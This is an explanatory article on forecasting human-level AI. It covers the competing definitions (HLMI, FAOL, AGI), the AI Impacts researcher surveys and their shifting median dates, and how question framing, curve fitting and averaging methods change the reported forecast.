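# Forecasting human-level AI from expert surveys and benchmark trends, and why the dates move

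## What human-level AI means in a forecast, and how a forecast is read

Human-level AI broadly means AI that matches people at most or all of the tasks they do. People estimate when it will arrive by surveying AI researchers, by putting the same questions to panels and forecasting websites over several years, and by extrapolating trends in test scores. These forecasts are usually quoted as dates, but a date means little unless the reader also knows which event the forecaster had in mind and how much probability they put on earlier and later years.

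Forecasts of human-level AI can refer to different events even when they use the same name. The most common name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of it that are in use. Language models drafted most of the text of this review, which comes from the American policy institute RAND, and staff checked it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even people who agree on "AI that can match humans at most tasks" can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

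### Four targets

Many of the most quoted dates refer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in several rounds since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

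Other respondents in the same survey answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. The questionnaire, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces, defines FAOL as the point where, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be close to it. Yet respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI in every round that Grace and her co-authors compared, a sign that people do not answer these questions by working through the definitions.

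The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in each mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

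Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probability estimates and earn points for accuracy, took a different route and assembled its target from tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives four, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. A single system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation;
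- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

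The system must also be unified enough to explain, for example, its own exam answers, so that a developer cannot simply combine four specialised programs. Metaculus conceded at the time that this was "an arguably somewhat lower bar". The question is now called "weakly general AI".

| Target | What the system must beat | Physical work included | Cost limit | Who rules that it has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
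| HLMI | Human workers, at every task | Yes | Cheaper than humans | Nobody named |
| FAOL | Human workers, in every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than humans | Nobody named |
| AGI, panel definition | The 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | No | Five times human cost | A majority of the panel |
| Weakly general AI | Set marks on four tests | No | None | Public demonstration or a credible claim by the developers; three people vote on disputes |

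HLMI is the most demanding of these definitions as written. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits a much higher price. A system that cannot wire a new house, one of the sample tasks in the AI Impacts survey, could therefore count as AGI for the panel but not as HLMI. The panel's definition is stricter in one respect, because it compares the machine with a very good professional, while the HLMI definition refers only to "human workers".

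Weakly general AI is a lower bar than the other definitions because it doesn't require a system to do anyone's job. It also tests partly different abilities, so a system might draft contracts better than most lawyers and still fail because nobody had got it through the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* reproduces a prediction market in which one bettor cited the game and the requirement for a unified system as the reason for betting against.

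The definition of human-level AI can shift a forecast by years. Metaculus runs a stricter question about the first "general AI" system, and the copy on the reference site Longterm Wiki includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of October 2027 for the weak version and July 2032 for the strict one. Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms tend to give early dates because their questions need checkable criteria, which narrow what a system must do and so make the question easier to satisfy. That seems generally right, though one odd criterion can also delay a question's resolution.

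### Feasible, on sale, in use

The HLMI and FAOL questions both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For the individual tasks in the same survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to. HLMI could therefore exist while nearly all workers still have their jobs. The panel's definition of AGI also requires the system to be for sale, but no employer has to buy it.

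Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products, and both from the point where it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power between states. They note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Nobody knows how long the gap will be. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs exists by 2034, and even odds that AI does half of those jobs less than ten years later. Adding the two gives roughly 2044 (medians do not add exactly, but the sum is close enough to show the size of the difference).

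Careful readers also confuse the two. The RAND review describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, but the wording of the question rules that out. Grace and colleagues suspected that some of their respondents had read the question the same way.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Winograd schemas are one example, and an SAT paper is another when it is used to test an AI system. Because the tasks and scoring rule stay the same, a rise from 40% to 60% in a year measures improvement on those tasks, and a forecaster can extrapolate the trend.

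However, the line can't rise past a perfect score. Once the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, the remaining points depend on a few unusual questions and on mistakes in the answer key, so the benchmark no longer separates a good system from a better one. This is called saturation. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that scores can be misleading even before then if test questions have leaked into the training data.

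A saturated benchmark shows that systems can do the benchmark's tasks under its test conditions. That result brings HLMI, or any other target, closer only to the extent that the tasks resemble the work in the target's definition. The link is direct for weakly general AI, whose criteria include a benchmark score, but anyone who claims a link to HLMI has to argue for it.

### Reading a probability curve

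A forecaster who takes uncertainty seriously gives a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year. Suppose that at the end of 2026 somebody forecasts when a household robot will first be able to cook a meal in a kitchen it has never seen. The figures in this example are invented.

| By the end of | Probability that the robot exists |
|---|---|
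| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 32% |
| 2039 | 47% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2042 | 55% |
| 2055 | 75% |
| 2080 | 90% |

The median date is 2040, where the curve crosses 50%. The 10–90% range runs from 2030 to 2080 and holds 80% of the probability. It extends ten years before the median and forty years after it, and this lopsidedness is common in forecasts of things nobody has built yet. The last 10% covers every year after 2080 and the possibility that the robot is never built.

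The chance of arrival in a given period is the difference between two entries. For 2040, that is 50% minus 47%, or 3%. So a forecaster with a median of 2040 thinks the robot is very unlikely to appear in that year. The median is only the date at which earlier and later arrival are equally likely. Two people can share a median even if one sees a 10% chance of arrival within four years and the other sees almost none. That early part of the curve may matter more than the middle to anyone who has to prepare for the event.

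Published forecasts report different parts of the probability curve. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of 19 April 2027, with quartiles at 9 January 2026 and 5 June 2030. Quartiles enclose only half the probability, so they make a forecast look more certain than a 10–90% range from the same curve would. AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fits a gamma distribution (a smooth curve that starts at zero and can have a long right tail) to them, and averages the curves. The 2023 result was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so this method cannot represent a respondent's belief that HLMI may never happen.

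The Forecasting Research Institute handles that possibility separately. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. People quoting the date can easily drop this condition. The two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), and the overall chance reaches 50% later, between 2050 and the conditional 75% date of 2065. These estimates are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but they show that "2050" is not directly comparable with the HLMI survey's "2047".

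### When the date moves

A revision is any change in a forecast date, and a slip is a revision to a later date. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved both ways in 2025. The median was 21 October 2027 in February and 19 April 2027 in August. By late October, the question page showed 17 October 2027 (Anthony, 2020). The date was revised six months earlier and then slipped six months, ending almost where it had been in February.

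A deadline can pass without anyone having changed a forecast, though people often count this as a slip. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* had a fixed deadline and resolved No. Forecasters had put the chance at 1% in late October, so the result was the one they expected. A median date, unlike a deadline, is itself a forecast that the event is as likely to happen after that date as before it. The median for weakly general AI once stood at 18 October 2025, according to the market that Mantic copied, and the question was still open after that day. Someone who gives sound medians on many unrelated questions should see about half of those dates pass before the event happens, so one passed median is weak evidence of a bad forecaster.

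A date can also appear to slip because the definition has become stricter. Metaculus first ran its four-test question under the title "Artificial General Intelligence" and now reserves the term "general AI" for its harder question. Anyone who compares an old "Metaculus date for AGI" with a new one may be comparing dates for two different definitions. The abbreviation HLMI has the same problem. In an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, it meant machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower standard than the newer survey's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The RAND review at one point attaches the older wording to the newer survey's results.

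The remaining wait is the median date minus today's date. It shrinks by a year each year if the median stays fixed, but if forecasters move the median a year later each year, the wait stays the same and the event never gets closer. The median was nearly fixed between the HLMI surveys of 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38. The median then moved earlier, and the wait was down to 18 years by the end of 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). As evidence of a constant wait, Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala, who analyzed a small dataset of older predictions and found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked.

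A forecast date can slip just because time passes without the event. If 2030 ends without the cooking robot and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the 10% probability assigned to the years up to 2030 is gone, and the new median is the year that splits the remaining 90% in half. That is the year when the original curve reaches 55% (10% plus 45%), which is 2042 in the table. (If F(t) is the original probability of arrival by year t, and the event has not happened by year s, the new median m solves F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2.) The date has slipped by two years in four, while the wait has fallen from fourteen years to twelve. If 2040 also ends without the robot, the median moves to 2055 and the wait rises to fifteen years, because the remaining probability is spread over the long tail of the curve. Only the part of a slip that exceeds this automatic shift is a sign that some capability proved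 harder than expected.

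## Surveys of AI researchers and the dates they gave

AI researchers have polled one another about human-level machines for more than fifty years. In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed people at a lecture series at University College London, and most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They turned out to be right, since machines still couldn't do everything people can do by 2022.

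A better-known poll followed in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll used the older, less demanding definition of HLMI, which covers most professions instead of every task.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent their questions to the 100 most-cited authors in AI, the members of a Greek AI association and the participants of three conferences, two of them about AGI. Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 people who answered came from the most-cited group. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI. People who attend such conferences probably expect AGI fairly soon, and this group did give the earliest dates. A survey with fewer of them would probably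 have produced a later median.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts avoided this problem by writing to everybody it could reach who had recently published at certain leading venues, whatever they worked on. It began in 2016 with researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace and four co-authors describe that round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They developed the questions in interviews with machine-learning researchers, emailed the invitations and paid people for finishing. AI Impacts has kept nearly all the questions since then, so the rounds are easy to compare.

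The second round ran in the summer of 2022 and drew 738 respondents, 17% of the people AI Impacts had contacted. For the October 2023 round, AI Impacts also recruited from three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The fourth round ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

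| Fieldwork | HLMI, median date | Wait in years | FAOL, median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 (at first 2059) | 38 (37) | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues first reported the 2022 survey's median date for HLMI as 2059, then got 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning. Portfolio still uses 2059. Only some respondents saw each question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL.

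Nearly all the movement in the HLMI date came after the summer of 2022. The date moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, then another five years earlier in the next fourteen. The extra venues don't seem to explain the jump in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of that year's respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The jump is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001, in a test on the respondents who gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities).

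ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two rounds. Grace and her co-authors mention these launches but don't claim that they caused the revision, and the survey has no question that would settle whether they did. Respondents did report whether progress in their own area of AI was faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2023, 60% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016, so most respondents were already reporting a speed-up in their own area in the earlier surveys. Perhaps they revised their dates because of language models that other people had built.

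The early part of the probability curve moved much less than the middle. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving went from 2029 to 2027. They had already allowed for a small chance of very early arrival, and the revision mostly moved probability out of the 2050s and later.

The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier over the next two rounds. The gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Much of that gap may come from the wording of the two questions.

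All these dates are averages of answers that differ a great deal. Grace and her co-authors point out that when answers are this far apart, few can be close to the truth, although the average of many poor guesses is sometimes fairly good. The respondents may not realise how much they disagree. When the 2023 survey asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

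AI Impacts writes to researchers who have published recently, so each round reaches partly different people, and a new date may reflect new respondents rather than changed minds. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Their 2019 survey went to 2,652 authors at NeurIPS and ICML, of whom 524 took part. The newly contacted researchers gave a median of 2060 for machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered AI Impacts in 2016. As a group, those people had put HLMI at 2062 in the earlier survey, and three years later they put it at 2076.

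This is the clearest shift to a later date in any of these surveys. With a curve as wide as theirs, three uneventful years would move the median by perhaps a year or two, so most of the fourteen-year shift reflects a real change of opinion. The 2019 respondents expected machines to reach many individual milestones sooner than researchers had expected in 2016, so disappointment with particular skills doesn't seem to be the reason.

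### The 39 tasks

The survey also covers much smaller achievements. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, and each respondent estimated dates for four, so every task received around 250 estimates. Respondents as a group gave all but six tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. (The preprint has "all but four" but lists six.) They gave even odds by 2028 to building a payment processing site from scratch, to writing a song that passes for a popular musician's new one, and to fine-tuning a language model (adapting it by further training) without help. They also expected folding laundry to be feasible within ten years.

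| The six tasks respondents expected last | Years from 2023 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
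| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

Only the wiring is manual work. The other five tasks are research or mathematics, which is close to what the respondents do for a living. The same tendency appears in the FAOL part of the survey, where respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. They named jobs in computing and mathematics more often than any other kind. They may be right, or they may know the difficulties of their own work better than those of a nurse's or a plumber's.

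The table includes no tasks that test skill with video or quick learning. The survey did ask about some, such as constructing a video from a new angle and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, but respondents expected machines to do both within ten years. In 2023, then, researchers as a group didn't expect these skills to take machines the longest to acquire.

The date for the Millennium problem is three years later than the 2047 median for HLMI, which is supposed to cover every task. Both dates can be right, because HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, who haven't solved most of these problems. But probably few respondents reasoned this way, especially since different random groups dated each task.

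Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks included in both rounds and later for the other 11. The average move was one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI, but most of the tasks were less than a decade away and had little room to move. If the wait for a task eight years off had shrunk in the same proportion as the wait for HLMI, its date would have moved about two years earlier. The researchers therefore revised their forecasts for HLMI proportionally more than those for the tasks, though the difference is smaller than when measured in years.

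Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The design of the questionnaire may explain part of this shift. AI Impacts kept every 2016 task on the list, even those that machines could arguably already do, and respondents answer in years from the present. A task that has already been automated can't receive a date in the past, so its date moves later with every round.

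That can't explain the changes in the forecasts for occupations. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for the full automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, none of which had happened. The date for AI researchers, the only other occupation on the list, moved earlier. So some dates in the AI Impacts series did slip, even though the headline HLMI date never moved later between rounds.

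### Two smaller polls

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods instead of dates in the survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These respondents may still expect AGI soon if they think somebody will find a better approach.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI already exists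 or will within five years, but 52.4% said that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the respondents must hold both views.

These figures can't be added to the AI Impacts series as a later data point. The Cybernews definition has no cost limit, leaves out manual work and doesn't require the system to do every task, so AGI in this sense could exist decades before HLMI. The poll also had only 103 respondents, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. It does show that in late 2026 a substantial minority of published researchers thought AGI already existed, at least by an easy definition.

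### Who doesn't answer

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to the latest round didn't reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the series, defends 2023's 15% response rate as normal for a survey of its size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys from 2003, which found a median response rate of 26% but implied a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate.

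A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent this bias by paying respondents around $50, sending repeated reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People who disliked the questions could still leave, and about 15% of those who looked at the first pages left without answering anything. Of the respondents, 95% finished, compared with 73% in 2022.

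AI Impacts also looked up demographic details of people who hadn't answered in 2023. Women had taken part at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers it contacted. Geography matters more for the dates. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the others, and they were 16% less likely than average to respond. This makes the published 2023 median slightly too late. Correcting for it would move the median earlier by less than two years, whatever share of the field these researchers make up, because the most the correction could be is roughly 16% of eleven years.

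People who worry about AI are a more obvious source of bias, since they have a reason to take part. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers probably respond more often. However, only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and the median answer on extinction risk was the same among those who had thought about these impacts little or not at all. This is weaker reassurance about the dates, because the comparison covers only the risk answers. Only 7.6% had thought extensively about when such machines would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore can't have dominated the survey, but most of the dates come from people who had given the subject little thought before the survey.

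The best-known criticism of the series also concerns extinction. After the 2023 results made headlines with a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey's funding and the framing of its questions. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on the dangers of AI, funded the survey. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias.

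Readers have to take her word about her motives, but the criticism is weaker against the change in dates than against any single date. AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in every round. If their wording pushes people towards early dates, it also did so in 2016 and 2022, so it can't explain why the median then moved from 2060 to 2042.

A more serious gap is in the survey's coverage of the companies that build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and Portfolio reports that its researchers think staff at these companies are probably under-represented, because the companies publish less and less at the six venues. Nobody knows what dates the missing staff would give, but Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, which suggests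 that including more company researchers would make the median date earlier. Chief executives have products to sell and investors to persuade, though, so their staff's views may be less extreme.

The latest figures were also old when they appeared. Grace and her co-authors released a preprint of the 2023 results within three months, but the 2024 results took 21 months. Quoting 2042 as researchers' view in October 2026 assumes that their opinion has not changed since December 2024. Their estimate moved by 13 years and then by five in the two preceding intervals, both of which were shorter.

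## How question wording and averaging change the surveyed date

The 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey comes from averaging the curves that AI Impacts fitted to each respondent's answers. Other reasonable ways of wording the question, fitting the curves or averaging them would have produced a different date from the same respondents.

### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts asked about every milestone in two ways and split the respondents between them at random. Half of them saw three probabilities and had to supply years: how long until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI? This is called the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half saw three periods and had to supply probabilities: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? This is the fixed-years framing. (The longest period in the other questions was usually 50 years. Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 began as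 a mistake in an earlier survey, and they kept it for consistency.)

Someone with a settled view should give the same curve with either wording, but the raw survey answers give two very different curves. Adamczewski (2024) set out these answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, as part of a reanalysis hosted by AI Impacts.

| What respondents saw | Median answer | 15th to 85th percentile |
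|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| HLMI within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

Respondents who were asked when human-level AI would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked how likely it would be in 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and their median didn't reach 50% until 40 years. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to each group separately, the 50% date was 17 years away (2040) for the first group, called fixed-probabilities, and 34 years away (2057) for the second, called fixed-years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

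The difference can't come from who answered, because each respondent got a version at random. It also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it affects smaller milestones. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the other group, about 85% of respondents gave a 50% chance by that year or earlier.

The reason for this is less clear. Extreme sceptics may be part of it, since a respondent who thinks HLMI is very remote can type 0% three times in the fixed-years version, while the other version makes them either name a year for a 10% chance or write "never". But this can't explain the whole difference, because the medians also differ, and they hardly depend on what the most sceptical people write. Perhaps people prefer moderate numbers whatever the question is, which would give earlier dates when they are asked for years than when they are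 asked for probabilities.

Neither framing is obviously the right one, so AI Impacts averages over both. This makes the published date somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't undermine the change between survey rounds. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

AI Impacts also derived a date indirectly, from estimates of past progress. It asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, it would need another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042, fairly close to the HLMI date. This is weak support for that date, since each projection covers only one area and assumes a constant pace, while most respondents reported acceleration.

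### Tasks or occupations

The wording of the target changes the surveyed date much more than whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023 the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined in terms of tasks, and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined in terms of occupations. In the 2024 round the two medians were still 56 years apart.

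These dates contradict each other, but each came from a different randomly chosen group, so no individual need hold both views. Taken literally, the two dates together describe AI that does everything better than people, followed by several generations in which the world stays roughly normal. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect that.

The gap also exists before any curve-fitting or averaging. The median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years for FAOL and 20 years for HLMI. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and HLMI a 30% chance. So the cause must be the questions or how people understood them.

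Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. If so, the two dates are forecasts of different events, and the gap isn't purely a framing effect. They also point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL respondents were first asked when several specific occupations would be automated.

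The raw answers allow a rough check on how much of the gap the instruction explains. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event and the questions differ only in the instruction. In the fixed-years framing, the average FAOL respondent gave a 25% chance within 50 years, while the average HLMI respondent gave 55% within 40 years if nothing seriously disrupts science. Both figures can hold only if the chance of avoiding a major disruption is at most 25/55, or about 45%. With medians instead of averages, the limit is 20%. Researchers would have to think a serious disruption to science in the next few decades is more likely than not. Some may, but the instruction probably explains only part of the gap.

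The questions about specific occupations seem a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations would become automatable, and then did the same for one they expected to be among the last. FAOL can't arrive until every occupation is automatable, so these questions should push a careful respondent towards a late date. HLMI respondents weren't reminded of the hardest cases in this way.

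In their preprint, Grace and colleagues mention two possible misreadings, which they thought of after piloting the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", and they may take FAOL to require adoption.

Nobody seems to have tested these explanations one at a time. AI Impacts could do so by giving the instruction about science to both groups, or by asking some respondents about FAOL before mentioning any particular job. Portfolio reports that the gap was still unexplained after the 2024 round.

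Sensitivity this large also makes surveys with different wording harder to compare. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI for their 2019 survey, so much of their data isn't directly comparable with the 2016 round. The new definition may therefore explain some of the fourteen-year slip among the researchers who took part in both surveys.

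### From three answers to a curve

A full curve for each respondent gives a probability for every year, so AI Impacts can combine the two framings and compare survey rounds more easily. The raw medians can't be combined across the two framings, because one group's answers are years and the other's are probabilities. They are also hard to compare between rounds, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one round and 2043 in the next.

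Before drawing the curves for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers that gave a lower probability for a later year, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. They also recorded "never" as 100 million years.

They then fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three points. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through a third. The mismatch often matters little. For a respondent whose answers match the medians (10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50), a gamma curve can reach 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

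A hypothetical respondent who expects HLMI fairly soon but allows for a long delay might answer 10% in 10 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 150. A gamma curve through the first two answers reaches 90% after only 35 years. By year 150 the curve is at nearly 100%, though the respondent gave a 10% chance that HLMI still wouldn't exist.

Fitting software has to decide how bad such a miss is. AI Impacts used squared error, which takes the difference between the respondent's probability and the curve's probability at each point, squares it and adds up the results:

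Squared error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the respondent's probability and qᵢ is the curve's. If the respondent answered 90% and the curve is at 100%, the penalty is 0.1², or 0.01. A curve that is too high at that point can't be penalized more than this, however badly it misrepresents the respondent's view. The same limit applies when the respondent answered 10% and the curve falls to 0%. A curve can therefore miss one of these outer answers and incur only a small penalty. Adamczewski found that the poor fits always matched the 50% answer and one outer answer well but missed the other.

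In one real case, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That looks like a difference of ten percentage points, but it turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of several thousand to 1. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which measures the miss differently:

Log loss = −Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

As the curve's probability qᵢ approaches 100%, the logarithm of 1 − qᵢ falls towards minus infinity, so the penalty grows without limit unless the respondent was also certain. Under squared error, a curve that gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90% is penalized about as much as one that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. Under log loss, the first penalty is about 26 times the second, measured against a perfect fit. Fitting with log loss therefore produces moderate errors at all three points rather than a huge one at the last.

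Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. Yet switching to log loss hardly moves the average curve. He also tried other standard distributions and "flexible" curves that pass through all three points, and these made little difference either. He fits the flexible curves with his own proprietary method, which his code calls through a paid service, but he published the fitted results so others can check them. He says he doesn't fully understand why such bad individual fits affect the average so little. Part of the reason is probably that most of the fits were acceptable.

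### Averaging people who disagree

AI Impacts averages the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 90%, a 10% and a 5% chance by some year. Their mean is 35%, but their median is 10%. Both are correct summaries, but the one high answer raises the mean, while the median would still be 10% if that answer were 11%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds, takes the nth root for n people and converts the result back into a probability. The three respondents have odds of 9, 1/9 and 1/19. The product is 1/19, its cube root is about 0.37, and the combined probability is 27%.

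| Three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10%, 5% | 35% | 10% | 27% |
| 90%, 10%, 0.1% | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 100%, 10%, 0% | 37% | 10% | Undefined |

This method is appealing because it gives extreme answers more weight. Somebody who gives 0.1% is claiming to know far more than somebody who gives 5%, but the difference has almost no effect on the ordinary mean. However, an answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero whatever everyone else thinks. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%, and if both answers appear, the result is undefined. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the survey because many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%.

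An analyst can get around this by capping the answers, for example by raising any below 10% to 10% and lowering any above 90% to 90%. In the first row of the table, this changes the 5% to 10% and the result to 32%, close to the ordinary mean. Adamczewski found a similar match in the HLMI and FAOL data. Using the ordinary mean is therefore roughly like treating answers below 10% or above 90% as too extreme to trust. He thinks this is too severe for a survey that asks people when they would be 90% sure. However, any other cap would also be a subjective choice and would change the result a great deal.

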